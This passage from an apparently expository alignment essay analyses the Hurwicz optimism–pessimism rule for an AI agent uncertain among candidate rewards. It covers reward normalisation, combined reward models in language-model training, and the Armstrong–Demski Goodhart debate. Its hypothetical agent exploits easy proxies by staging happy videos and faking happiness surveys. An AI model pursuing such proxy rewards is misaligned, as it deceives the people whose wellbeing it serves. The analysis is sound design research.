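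Finding the known probability that a person considers equivalent to each bet is not enough to identify α either. In one of their examples, a person is indifferent between a bet on yellow and a 66% chance of winning, and between a bet against yellow and a 26% chance. Those answers fit equally well with a probability of yellow between 0.5 and 0.9 and α = 0.6, or a probability between 0.65 and 0.75 and α = 0.9.

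Their method uses the urns with a known range of probabilities from Hill's model, and matches the bets on and against yellow to bets on red and blue. If the probability of red lies between L and H, the values of the two urn bets add up to 1 − (2α − 1)(H − L) and differ by L + H − 1. The same formulas hold for the bets on and against yellow, with the person's own lowest and highest probabilities in place of L and H. When the bets match, both the sums and the differences are equal, so the two ranges have the same width and midpoint unless alpha is 1/2. The urn's range is therefore the person's own range at any other alpha. For example, a range from 0.5 to 0.9 and a price of 0.66 for the bet on red imply an alpha of 0.6.

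In three experiments with 233 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues found that most students had a range of probabilities rather than a single one, and that the ranges were narrower when the students had more information. So the procedure is feasible with people, though each session took about an hour. An auditor could give an AI agent similar choices between a policy and a lottery with a stated range of probabilities. This would work only if the agent believed the stated range and Hill's assumption of a single alpha held.

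The other remedy is to record the agent's uncontroversial comparisons as well as its forced choices. By Frick and colleagues' theorem, the two rankings together determine alpha and the prior set. Uncontroversial comparisons of policies with at most two different values are enough, because they reveal the lowest and highest probability the agent gives to each group of candidates. These probabilities and the forced choices determine alpha, which then determines the rest of the prior set if alpha isn't 1/2.

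The procedure distinguishes the two agents introduced at the start of this section. When forced to choose between a unit bet on the first candidate and a sure value, both switch when the sure value is 1/3. The agent with α = 3/4 finds the choice uncontroversial only if the sure value is below 1/6 or above 5/6, and the formula gives α = (5/6 − 1/3)/(5/6 − 1/6) = 3/4. For the fully pessimistic agent, the limits are 1/3 and 2/3, so the formula gives α = 1.

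If an AI agent can ask someone for help, its requests could serve as the record of contested comparisons. But if asking takes a lot of time or money, or if training has discouraged it, the agent will settle some contested comparisons by itself. Those comparisons will look uncontested, so the prior set will seem narrower than it is, and the alpha calculated from it will seem further from 1/2 than it is.

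## Why the units of each candidate reward matter

A designer who sets α = 3/4, or an auditor who tries to measure α, assumes that a point under one candidate reward is worth the same as a point under another. Economists can assume this because their models have one utility function and many priors. In Ellsberg's bets, the prize is worth the same whether the winning ball is red or black, and the decision-maker is unsure only about which ball will be drawn. Her utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale, but changing them affects every value in the same way, so her options keep the same ranking under the Hurwicz rule.

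Each candidate reward has its own zero and unit. Suppose a designer replaces a reward function R with cR + b, where c is positive. In a task that never ends, with discount factor γ, a policy worth V is now worth cV + b/(1 − γ), so the policies keep their order. (If the agent's actions decide when the task ends, adding a constant can matter, because it makes staying longer more or less attractive.) An agent certain of its goal would act the same with either version, so nobody can infer from its behaviour how many points under R1 are worth one point under R2.

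### Changing the scale of one candidate

Suppose the designer of the happy-videos agent halves every value under R2. Stage videos is then worth 5 instead of 10, Help and film 1.5 instead of 3, and Keep to routine 2 instead of 4.

| Policy | Worst value | Best value | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage videos | 0 | 5 | 5 − 5α |
| Help and film | 1.5 | 7 | 7 − 5.5α |
| Keep to routine | 2 | 4 | 4 − 2α |

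Help and film now beats Stage videos at every α, so the switch point at 1/2 disappears, and the one at 3/4 moves to 6/7. An agent with α = 0.4 used to stage videos, and one with α = 0.8 kept to its routine. Both now help and film, even though the best action under each candidate reward is the same as before.

Shifting a reward's zero point can matter as much as changing its units. If the designer keeps the original units and adds 5 to every value under R2, the worst and best values become 0 and 15 for Stage videos, 5 and 8 for Help and film, and 4 and 9 for Keep to routine. The agent then chooses Help and film at every alpha above 7/12, including full pessimism, and never chooses Keep to routine. Maximin also depends on the scales, even though it has no alpha to set.

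Ranking policies by their average reward depends on the units of each candidate reward but not on its zero point. Adding a constant to R2 raises every policy's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Changing R2's units has the same effect as changing its weight. Alpha-maxmin over a set of priors also depends on the zero points, because the constant adds more to expected reward under priors that give R2 more probability.

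*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a less artificial example. An assistant books flights for Alice, who can pay $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. She asks for the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past choices suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The flights' lower values under these two rewards are −82, −47, −56 and −82 respectively, so a maximin assistant books the $2 flight. Multiplying the first reward by 3 doesn't change which flight scores highest under it, but the lower values become −246, −141, −72 and −82, so the assistant books the $6 flight.

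Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant treat every intermediate trade-off between money and time as possible and ask Alice before booking. This makes the exchange rate another thing for the assistant to learn, which is probably the best approach when someone is available to ask.

Training sometimes gives the candidates a common scale. If the agent received numerical rewards and every candidate reproduces those numbers, the candidates agree on zero and unit in the situations training covered. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" gave the same reward at the same moment during training. In the happy-videos table, Keep to routine is worth 4 under all three candidates for the same reason, and halving R2 would contradict the training record. Candidates inferred from demonstrations or from comparisons between answers have no record of numerical rewards to fix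 their scale. Even matched numbers calibrate the candidates only in familiar situations. A reward that counts footage might rise a thousandfold once the agent has more cameras, and the training data don't show whether that should matter a thousand times as much.

### Four ways to set a common scale

If the candidate rewards have no shared scale, the designer has to impose one through a *normalisation*, which fixes the zero, the unit or both for each candidate. The choice of normalisation changes which policy ranks highest.

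| Scale | Stage videos wins | Help and film wins | Keep to routine wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | α below 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | above 3/4 |
| Original values, R2 halved | never | below 6/7 | above 6/7 |
| Attainable range | tied with Help and film below 0.7 | tied with Stage videos below 0.7 | above 0.7 |
| Gain over the routine | below 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | above 3/4 |
| Gain over the routine, largest gain set to 1 | never alone | below 6/7 | above 6/7 |
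| Equal variance | below 0.34 | 0.34 to 0.73 | above 0.73 |
| Shortfall from the best policy | tied with Help and film below 1/2 | tied with Stage videos below 1/2 | above 1/2 |

At α = 0.6, some of these scales lead the agent to help and film, another leads it to keep to its routine, and another leaves it indifferent between helping and staging videos. Readers can therefore predict little about the agent's behaviour from alpha unless they also know how the rewards were normalised.

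Scaling by **attainable range** gives the worst available policy 0 and the best 1 under each candidate. Stage videos becomes (0, 1, 0), Help and film (1, 0, 1) and Keep to routine (4/7, 1/7, 2/3). This assumes that the gap between the best and worst the agent can do matters equally under every candidate, which is hard to believe if one candidate concerns people's lives and another the quality of the footage. The method also produces ties, because any policy that is best under one candidate and worst under another scores exactly 1 − α.

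The range also depends on which policies are available. If we add a policy of doing nothing, worth 0 under all three candidates on the original scale, the rescaled extremes become 0 and 1 for Stage videos, 0.3 and 1 for Help and film, and 0.4 and 0.8 for Keep to routine. The agent would never choose to do nothing, but adding that option changes the rescaled values, and Help and film now wins outright at every alpha between 0 and 2/3. A designer could prevent such changes by computing the range once, from a fixed list of policies.

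**Gain over a default.** The designer subtracts from each policy's value what a default policy earns under the same candidate. With the routine as default, Stage videos becomes (−4, 6, −2) and Help and film becomes (3, −1, 1). Adding a constant to R2 no longer matters, because the default's value changes by the same amount. The agent leaves the default for another policy only if that policy's best gain is more than α/(1 − α) times its worst loss, which is three times at α = 3/4. This gives alpha a meaning people can debate, provided the default is about equally acceptable whichever candidate is right.

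The units are still not fixed, and halving R2 still moves the upper switch point to 6/7. The designer can fix them by dividing each candidate reward by the largest gain over the default available under it, which is 3 for R1, 6 for R2 and 1 for R3. This assumes that the best possible improvement on the default matters equally under every candidate. It has odd effects when a candidate leaves little room to improve. Stage videos' loss of 2 under R3 stays at 2 after the division, while its loss of 4 under R1 shrinks to 4/3, so the loss under R3 becomes its worst result. If the default is already the best policy under some candidate, the largest gain is 0 and the division is impossible.

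**Equal variance** scaling subtracts each candidate reward's mean across policies and divides by its standard deviation. This gives Stage videos (−1.28, 1.40, −1.34), Help and film (1.16, −0.86, 1.07) and Keep to routine (0.12, −0.54, 0.27). It assumes that a typical difference between policies matters equally under every candidate. What counts as typical depends on the list of policies, so adding five slightly different ways of staging videos would change the scale.

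**Shortfall from the best policy.** The shortfalls used in minimax regret are (7, 0, 3) for Stage videos, (0, 7, 0) for Help and film and (3, 6, 1) for Keep to routine. The *regret-based Hurwicz rule* picks the policy with the lowest

α × (largest shortfall) + (1 − α) × (smallest shortfall)

Stage videos scores 7α, as does Help and film, and Keep to routine scores 1 + 5α. The lowest score wins, so the routine wins when alpha is above 1/2 and the other two tie for the win below it. This rule is the ordinary Hurwicz rule with each candidate's zero moved to its best available value. It sets the zeros but not the units, so halving R2 changes the result, and Help and film wins at every alpha between 0 and 2/3. If the designer also divides each shortfall by the candidate's range, every shortfall equals 1 minus the range-scaled value, so scoring by shortfall and scoring by range-scaled value always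 give the same choice.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret, the case α = 1, to an agent that knows only a set of feasible reward functions. They prefer it to maximin because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function. It also guarantees that if the chosen policy's largest shortfall is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward function is right.

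The guarantee is measured in points, so a candidate with inflated numbers can dominate it. Suppose Stage videos is worth 1,000 under R2 instead of 10. The largest shortfall is then 997 for Help and film, 996 for Keep to routine and still 7 for Stage videos, so even the most cautious regret-minimising agent stages videos. A maximin agent would keep to its routine. The optimistic term is also odd, because any policy that is best under at least one candidate has a smallest shortfall of 0, however small its lead.

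Regan and Boutilier largely avoid the problem of units because their uncertainty concerns one user's reward. The system asks her whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least some number. It can put the question as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, so all the feasible reward functions share her scale. The designer of the happy-videos agent could do something similar by picking two outcomes and stating, for each candidate, how much the difference between them would matter if that candidate were right. She would have to defend these judgements of importance, but others could at least criticise them, whereas using the equal-variance or range method involves the same judgements without stating them.

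### Multiplying values instead

The ranking of policies under Armstrong's proposed mix, log R1 + log R2, does not depend on the units of either reward. Multiplying R2 by a positive number c, for example, adds log c to every policy's total. Maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product. If we apply the mix to policy values and extend it to all three candidates, the products are 0 × 10 × 2 = 0 for Stage videos, 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 for Help and film and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for Keep to routine. Halving R2 changes these to 0, 52.5 and 32, and Help and film still ranks first.

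The mix needs a meaningful zero instead. A logarithm is defined only for positive numbers and falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so a policy worth nothing under one candidate loses to any policy with positive value under all of them. Moving a candidate's zero can also change which policy the agent chooses, so the choice is arbitrary if the zero is. Lowering every value under R2 by 2.5 changes the products to 0, 17.5 and 24, and the agent keeps to its routine. Raising every value under R1 by 22 changes the products to 440, 435 and 416, and the agent stages videos.

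Each candidate's zero can be set at the reward it gives a default policy. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem uses the same product, with each party's gain measured from what it would get without a deal. With the routine as the default, none of the happy-videos policies gains under all three candidates, but some mixtures do. The product is highest when the agent stages videos with probability about 0.22 and otherwise helps and films. This mixture is close to the one a maximin agent would choose on the original scale, and it stays the same if the zero or unit of any candidate changes. If no available policy improves on the default under every candidate, the method gives the agent no reason to leave the default.

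The mix has no alpha, so the curvature of the logarithm fixes how cautious it is. Taking logarithms removes the dependence on units, but every candidate counts equally, so duplicates can still change the agent's choice. Adding two near-copies of R2 to the original three candidates brings the products to 945 for Help and film and 1,024 for Keep to routine, and the agent returns to its routine.

Ken Binmore, an economist who works on decisions too complex for ordinary probability, considers a multiplicative rule that keeps alpha. It scores an uncertain event by a weighted geometric mean of its lower and upper probabilities. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, notes that his derivation of the usual Hurwicz average would allow this form too if he did not require smoothness at the point where both probabilities are 0. He puts alpha on the upper probability. With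 alpha on the worst value, the same formula for policies is

(worst value)^α × (best value)^(1 − α)

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, calls the geometric version more attractive, partly because it has ambiguity aversion built in. At α = 1/2, an event whose probability is known only to lie between 0.25 and 0.75 scores about 0.43, compared with 0.5 under the arithmetic average.

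In the happy-videos example, Stage videos scores 0 under the geometric rule at every positive alpha. Help and film wins when alpha is below about 0.66, and Keep to routine wins above that. Halving R2 doesn't move this switch point, because R2 supplies the worst value of both policies and the best value of neither. Doubling R2 makes the worst and best values 5 and 7 for Help and film and 4 and 8 for Keep to routine. Keep to routine then wins below about 0.37 and Help and film wins above it, so more pessimism now makes the agent leave its routine. As with the ordinary Hurwicz rule, the agent's choice under the geometric rule stays the same when all the candidates' units are rescaled by the same factor, but it can change when only one candidate's units are rescaled.

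For options with several possible results, Binmore builds a different rule from products. He sets the worst possible outcome to 0 and the best to 1. For three states about which the agent knows nothing, with values x, y and z, the score with alpha on the pessimistic side is

αxyz + (1 − α)[1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z)]

The pessimistic term treats any chance of losing as a certain loss, and the optimistic term treats any chance of winning as a certain win. At α = 1 only the product remains, so the rule ranks policies as Armstrong's mix does. Dividing the happy-videos values by 10 gives scores of 1 − α for Stage videos, 0.895 − 0.79α for Help and film, and 0.784 − 0.72α for Keep to routine. Stage videos wins when α is below 1/2, and Help and film wins when α is above 1/2. Unlike the Hurwicz rule, this rule uses intermediate values. Its optimistic term still depends on the units, though, and halving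 R2 makes Help and film win at every α.

### Combining learned reward models

Developers of language models face this problem in practice when they train on several reward models at once. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The difference between two answers' rewards gives the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every answer's reward leaves the model's fit to those choices unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. The unit is less arbitrary, since a difference of one point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. But the difference in rewards measures how reliably people prefer one answer, which can be very different from how much the choice matters to them.

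One remedy is to choose a reference answer for each prompt and convert every reward into the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference. If the judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, summing these logarithms over several properties gives the log-probability that the answer beats the reference on all of them. For example, one answer might beat the references for helpfulness and harmlessness with probability 0.9 each, and another with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum, because the second answer's strong result on harmlessness makes up for its poor one on helpfulness. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the balanced answer scores higher after the conversion.

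Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to be both helpful and harmless. The reference was a polite refusal for harmlessness and the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's answers for helpfulness. Evaluator models that were not used in training judged the results. Summing the transformed rewards worked substantially better than summing the raw ones, however strongly the training penalised drift from the original model. The raw sum usually did badly on one of the two properties. The method works like Armstrong's mix, but its zero has a definite meaning, which is an answer certain to lose to the reference. It still depends on a well-chosen reference. Helpfulness and harmlessness are also both wanted, whereas candidate rewards are rival guesses and at most one may be right, so doing well under all of them is then only a hedge.

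Recent work mostly scales rewards to equal variance. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately before adding them. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives an answer the same training signal, 0.71, whether it passes one more test than its rival or passes both while its rival fails both. Under GDPO the signals are 0.71 and 1.41 respectively.

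*Two is better than one* (2026) measured what happens without separate normalisation. Its two rewards were a vote among clusters of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's certainty about its own answer, whose scale depends on vocabulary size. When training combined the rewards before normalising, the certainty reward dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning symbolic music into programs, adopts separate normalisation because high-variance rewards can otherwise dominate regardless of the weights the developer intended.

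Scaling rewards to equal variance creates problems when a reward hardly varies. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a formatting reward that every answer in a group earns, where a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Because the constant is tiny, a reward that varies only slightly can still have its differences magnified to the size of the other rewards' differences. A candidate reward under which all policies are nearly equal could then supply the worst value that decides the agent's choice.

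These experiments add up rewards that the developers want together. They are good evidence that scale can decide the outcome, but they do not test which scale suits rival candidate rewards or a rule based on worst and best values. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still reinforce each other after separate normalisation, so two versions of the same reward pull the sum towards what they share. Exact copies would not change the result of the Hurwicz rule, however, if they were normalised in the same way.

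## Arguments a designer could give for a value of alpha

Once the designer has chosen a scale for the candidate rewards, she can choose alpha. The axioms allow any value, but on the original scale the happy-videos agent helps and films only when alpha is between 1/2 and 3/4. She could copy the attitudes of the people the agent serves, tune alpha until the agent performs well, or try to argue for a value directly.

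### Naming a sure value

The simplest argument is based on the designer's own preference. It uses the comparison that fixed alpha in the derivation of the Hurwicz formula. If she considers a sure value c exactly as good as a policy that might be worth anything from 0 to 1, alpha is 1 − c. If c is 0.4, for example, alpha is 0.6, so the agent helps and films.

The Hurwicz rule applies the alpha implied by one answer to every other range, though the designer may want more caution at higher stakes. For a policy worth between 0 and 1,000, she might accept as little as a sure 100 instead, which implies an alpha of 0.9. For a policy that could lose up to 10 points and can't gain any, she might accept a sure loss of up to 4 instead, which implies an alpha of 0.4. Neither answer is foolish, but a single alpha can reproduce only one of them. To describe outcomes as losses, she also needs a zero point,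 such as what the routine would earn.

Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *What If We Only Know Hurwicz's Optimism-Pessimism Parameter with Interval Uncertainty?*, start from the observation that one person's decisions often imply different alphas in different situations. They replace a policy's range of values with the range of scores that the different alphas give it, do the same to this narrower range, and continue until only one number is left. If the alphas run from α₁ to α₂, the result is the same as using

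α = α₁ / (1 − (α₂ − α₁))

For alphas from 0.4 to 0.9, this method gives 0.8, so the agent keeps to its routine. The method suits someone whose answers vary for no particular reason. But this designer's answers vary because the stakes vary, and the agent would apply 0.8 whether the stakes were large or small.

Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed a rule that lets alpha vary. As Denœux explains, it uses a *local pessimism index*, a separate alpha for each pair of worst value w and best value b. To find the index for a pair, the designer compares two prospects. She knows only that the first is worth between w and b. The second is worth w with probability α and b with probability 1 − α. The index is the α that makes her indifferent between them. The Hurwicz rule is the special case in which the index is the same for every pair.

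Comparing the policy with a lottery instead of a sure value also separates ambiguity from ordinary risk. Suppose the designer is indifferent between a sure 0.4 and a policy ranging from 0 to 1, and also between a sure 0.4 and a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. Her index for that range is then 1/2. The sure-value test gave 0.6 only because she dislikes risk in general, and the values themselves should already reflect that dislike.

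Jaffray's rule doesn't allow every pattern of caution. If alpha jumped from 0.5 to 0.9 whenever the gap between worst and best value exceeded 10, a policy ranging from 0 to 10 would score 5 and one ranging from 0 to 11 would score 1.1, so improving the best value would make the policy worse. A gradual increase avoids this. For example, the designer could set

α(w, b) = (b − w) / (b − w + k)

where k is the gap at which alpha reaches 1/2. The score is then w + k(b − w)/(b − w + k), so a policy's best value can never add more than k points to its worst. With k = 4, Stage videos scores about 2.9, Help and film 5 and Keep to routine 4. Help and film wins for any k between 4/3 and about 16.4. With k = 4, no number of points under R2 could make the agent stage videos, because the score would stay below 4. The designer has to say how many points an unlimited upside could be worth, which is an easier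 question than what alpha should be, though the answer still depends on the scale.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A designer may want a high alpha because the agent could do irreversible harm. This argument assumes that a policy's worst value reflects that harm and that the right response is to give that value more weight.

Suppose staging videos would permanently ruin people's lives, and R1 therefore assigns the policy −20 instead of 0. Stage videos then scores 10 − 30α, which is below the score of Help and film at every alpha above 3/26, or about 0.12. The harm has lowered the switch point from 1/2 without any change in alpha. If the designer also raises alpha because of the harm, she counts it twice. If she raises it above 3/4, the agent also stops helping people, even though helping them wouldn't ruin anyone's life, because alpha applies to every policy whether or not its effects are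 reversible.

An insurance problem in Jaffray and Jeleva (2007), in *Information Processing under Imprecise Risk with the Hurwicz criterion*, shows where the size of a harm belongs. A person can pay a premium Π to insure against a loss L, and knows only that the probability of the loss lies between p and q. If every dollar matters equally to her, she buys the insurance when

α × (q − p) ≥ Π/L − p

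A worse harm makes a person more careful without making her more pessimistic, because alpha multiplies the uncertainty about the probability, and the size of the loss is a separate factor. If the probability of a loss is between 1% and 10% and the insurance premium is 5% of the loss, she insures when her alpha is at least 0.44. If the loss doubles and the amount of the premium doesn't change, an alpha of 0.17 is enough.

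If the candidates leave out the harm, raising alpha gives more weight to an incorrect value. The candidates can easily leave it out, since they only had to fit the training evidence, and perhaps nothing irreversible happened in training.

A designer can also forget that an irreversible policy removes the chance to change course later. Suppose the agent runs for ten periods, the table gives the value per period, and someone will announce after the first period which candidate is right. The agent could keep to its routine for one period and then follow the best policy for the announced candidate. This plan is worth 67 under R1, 94 under R2 and 49 under R3. If staging videos commits the agent for all ten periods, it is worth 0, 100 and 20 under the same candidates. The flexible plan scores higher at every alpha above about 0.11, so even a fairly optimistic agent waits once the calculation includes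 what it will learn.

A better version of the argument concerns harms that none of the candidates describe. Candidates that fit the same training evidence tend to agree about familiar behaviour. A wide gap between a policy's worst and best values therefore suggests that the policy leads to unfamiliar situations, where there may be harms that every candidate misses. A high alpha penalises such gaps without counting any harm twice. How high alpha should be depends on how reliably disagreement between the candidates indicates unfamiliar situations, which a designer would have to test for her own system.

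### The candidate that is easiest to satisfy

Another reason to distrust best values is that an agent searching through many policies will find some that do extremely well under whichever candidate is easiest to satisfy, and footage of smiling people is easier to produce than happiness. Giving weight to the best value rewards these policies, which is why the agent stages videos when alpha is below 1/2. Armstrong has made a similar point about agents that average over candidates, which put their effort into those that are easy to optimise and not too improbable. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated most. He would rescale the candidates to correct it, which leaves the designer to choose a normalisation.

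The argument's strength depends on how the designer generated the candidates. If she wrote down three considered accounts of happiness, a high value under any of them may be worth something. If a program listed every reward function that fits the data, a policy can probably satisfy some of them with a trick, and each addition to the list can raise a policy's best value but never lower it. The Hurwicz rule chooses a policy with a large enough best value at any alpha below 1, as it chose Pittarelli's action worth up to 950 at 0.99. The argument therefore supports full pessimism or a cap on what the best value can add, like k in the example of Jaffray's rule, but not a particular alpha between 1/2 and 1.

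The case for pessimism also depends on whether the intended reward is among the candidates. If it is, a policy's worst value is a guaranteed minimum for its value under the intended reward. Pessimism can fail badly when the intended reward is missing. Suppose the intended reward is R1, which the designer never thought of, and the agent has a further option of both staging videos and faking the surveys in which people report being happy. This option is worth 8 under R2 and R3 but 0 under R1. A fully pessimistic agent that considers only R2 and R3 chooses it, because its worst value is 8 and the routine's is 4. Adding R1 to the list would lower the option's worst value to 0, so the agent would keep to its routine.

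When the intended reward is on the list, the guarantee gives the designer a way to calculate alpha. Suppose no policy is worth more than M under any candidate, and some fallback policy is worth at least s under all of them. The agent's chosen policy must score at least s. Its best value is at most M, so its worst value w satisfies

αw + (1 − α)M ≥ s

To make sure that w is at least some floor f, where f is below s, she needs

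α ≥ (M − s) / (M − f)

In the happy-videos table, M is 10 and the routine gives s = 4. A floor of 1 requires an alpha of at least 2/3, and a floor of 2 requires at least 3/4. The designer still has to choose the floor, but she can explain it as the least the agent must achieve under the intended reward. The required alpha also depends on how easily the agent can exploit the candidate rewards. It approaches 1 if simple tricks make M very large.

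### What neutrality treats alike

A designer with no reason to expect either good or bad luck might weight the two extremes equally by setting alpha to 1/2. Schubert (1995) defends a version of this argument in *On ρ in a Decision-Theoretic Apparatus of Dempster-Shafer Theory*. He builds on Thomas Strat's interpretation of the weight on the best value as the probability that ambiguity will resolve as favourably as possible. If the decision-maker has no evidence about that probability, Schubert assumes that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone who maximises expected utility would then make the same choice as if the weight were 1/2.

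Schubert restricts the assumption to cases where neither the decision-maker nor an adversary controls the outcome, the decision-maker cares about both gains and losses, and there is no evidence about how the ambiguity will resolve. An agent that optimises over candidate rewards may not meet the last condition, because search tends to exploit easy candidates, which is evidence that high best-case values will disappoint.

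In the happy-videos example, setting alpha to 1/2 doesn't settle the choice, because Stage videos ties with Help and film at 5. Stage videos scores worst under R1 and best under R2, and Help and film does the reverse. At 1/2 the agent therefore averages R1 and R2 for both policies and ignores R3. A designer who wanted to be neutral between the three candidate rewards would average all of them, which favours Help and film.

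That neutrality depends on how the designer counts the candidates, as the near-copy of R2 showed. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this sensitivity can't be a decisive objection to equal weights, because every plausible rule shares it. The Hurwicz rule avoids the sensitivity, but only by sometimes giving an option no credit for doing better under one candidate and worse under none.

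He suggests counting two states as different if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but he expects this to produce a huge number of states. An agent that applied this test to its candidate rewards would treat almost every near-copy of R2 as separate, and the copies would together outweigh R1.

An alpha of 1/2 is also the only value that treats gains and losses symmetrically, so that reversing the sign of every candidate reward always reverses the ranking of policies. A designer who would rather prevent a disaster than achieve an equally large success has no reason to want this symmetry. A designer who argues from neutrality has to say whether she means neutrality between the best and worst cases, among the candidate rewards, or between gains and losses.

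### When pessimism leads to inaction

Full pessimism can prevent an agent from doing anything new. The routine policy keeps a decent worst value, while each added candidate reward can lower the worst value of every other policy. If the candidate set is large enough, nearly every departure from the routine will be terrible under some candidate. According to Denœux, Ma and colleagues set alpha equal to a measure of how unspecific the evidence is, so an agent with no evidence defaults to full pessimism, an alpha of 1. Denœux considers the criterion weakly justified, although it does avoid Ellsberg's paradox.

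Lowering alpha below 1 can make things worse if an implausible candidate is causing the trouble. Suppose a fourth candidate, R4, rewards leaving people undisturbed. It fits the training evidence because the agent rarely disturbed anyone, but the designer thinks it is an absurd account of what she wants. Under R4, Stage videos is worth 0, Help and film −20, and Keep to routine 4.

| What the designer does about R4 | Score of Help and film | Alphas at which Help and film wins |
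|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 7 − 27α | none |
| Limits its probability to 2% | 7 − 4.46α | about 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Removes it | 7 − 4α | 1/2 to 3/4 |

With R4 in the set, the agent keeps to its routine when alpha is above 0.6 and stages videos, the worst option under R1, when alpha is below 0.6. No value of alpha makes it help and film, the policy the designer wants, because the set includes R4, a candidate she doesn't believe.

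Removing R4 solves the problem, but if the designer is wrong about R4, the agent will never take it into account again. Limiting R4's probability is safer because a large enough loss under R4 can still change the agent's choice. If Help and film were worth −1,000 under R4, the agent would not choose it even with R4's probability limited to 2%. This is reasonable if she believes both the 2% limit and the −1,000 value.

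Once the designer has dealt with implausible candidates, the argument from inaction supports setting alpha below 3/4, so that the agent will give up one point of worst value to gain three points of best value. The argument is stronger when the agent loses more by staying with the routine. If the agent can quickly learn from someone which candidate is right, it loses little by waiting, and a high alpha does little damage.

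### Whether probabilities could do the same work

Armstrong objects to taking a minimum over reward functions, which is the case α = 1. He argues that if a designer has a good reason to be pessimistic, she can build it into a probability distribution over the candidates and weigh it against everything else she cares about. The same objection applies to any alpha that a designer defends with reasons.

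The dispute concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises for the measure. Armstrong imagines an agent that knows all the variables that might matter but not which ones do. Some may be valuable, others may be so necessary that nothing else counts without them, and others may be disastrous if they go wrong. He compares an agent that averages over these possibilities with one that maximises the minimum across them.

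The averaging agent and the minimising agent both avoid possible disasters, because a severe enough loss also dominates an average. They differ in how they treat variables that might be necessary. If exactly one of a trillion trillion variables is necessary and the agents don't know which, the averaging agent treats losing any one of them as a tiny chance of losing everything, and will accept that chance for a large enough gain. The minimising agent treats every variable as indispensable. If one is already lost, it would sacrifice nearly all other value for a minute chance of restoring it.

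A designer who still prefers the minimum presumably fears that the average would go badly wrong in some case. Armstrong would ask how bad that case is and how much she would give up to avoid it, then include the answer in the average. If she can't describe the case, it is unclear why the minimum would avoid it. He says he hasn't fully proven the argument, and he grants that the minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at accounting for all their preferences.

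In the happy-videos example, the designer could say directly that R2 is probably a misreading. If R1 and R3 share the remaining probability equally, Help and film has a higher average reward than Stage videos whenever R2's probability is below 5/12. Many designers would find that judgement about R2 easier to defend than an alpha above 1/2.

#### Doubts about averaging

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski doubts that averaging over candidate rewards makes optimisation safe. A weighted mixture of slightly wrong rewards is itself slightly wrong, so if optimising one slightly wrong reward is dangerous, he sees no reason why optimising the mixture should be safe. The mixture may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but that is only a difference of degree. Averaging also gives the agent little reason to hedge, because it will still accept a terrible result under one candidate in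 exchange for moderate gains under many others.

Demski estimates that the intended reward needs more than half the probability to be sure of any influence. Suppose every candidate's values run from 0 to 1 and the intended reward has probability p. A policy that is perfect under all the other candidates and worthless under the intended one averages 1 − p, while a policy that does the opposite averages p. If p is below 1/2, an agent that maximizes the average chooses the first policy and sacrifices the intended reward. The usual guarantees for Bayesian methods also assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but he questions whether human preferences amount to a single reward function.

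Armstrong replied in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the one-half threshold holds only if the intended reward is roughly linear in resources. If losing something important sharply reduces value, an averaging agent will try to avoid that loss even at a probability below one-half. He also defines human preferences as the output of a procedure, so a large enough set of hypotheses includes the correct answer by construction. Demski would rather not assume anything about resources. He hopes that candidate rewards fitted to the same data overlap enough that an agent can't easily satisfy some while completely failing others, though he doubts that this is sufficient. They agreed that such extra information helps, but they did not agree that it solves the problem.

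Demski's doubts don't automatically favour the Hurwicz rule, because it also needs the intended reward to be on the list and also optimises a mixture of imperfect rewards. But in the happy-videos example, any alpha above 0.6 guarantees that the agent never chooses a policy worth 0 under the intended reward. Averaging with fixed probabilities gives the same guarantee only if the intended reward has a probability above 0.6. Since the designer doesn't know which of the three candidates is intended, each would need a probability above 0.6, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1.

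#### Probabilities that follow the policy

The Hurwicz rule avoids this limit by weighting the rewards differently for different policies. With an alpha of 0.6, the agent assesses Stage videos as though R1 had a probability of 0.6, R2 a probability of 0.4 and R3 a probability of 0. For Help and film, it swaps the probabilities of R1 and R2. This makes Strat's interpretation hard to accept as a belief, because the probability that R1 is right can't depend on which policy the agent is considering.

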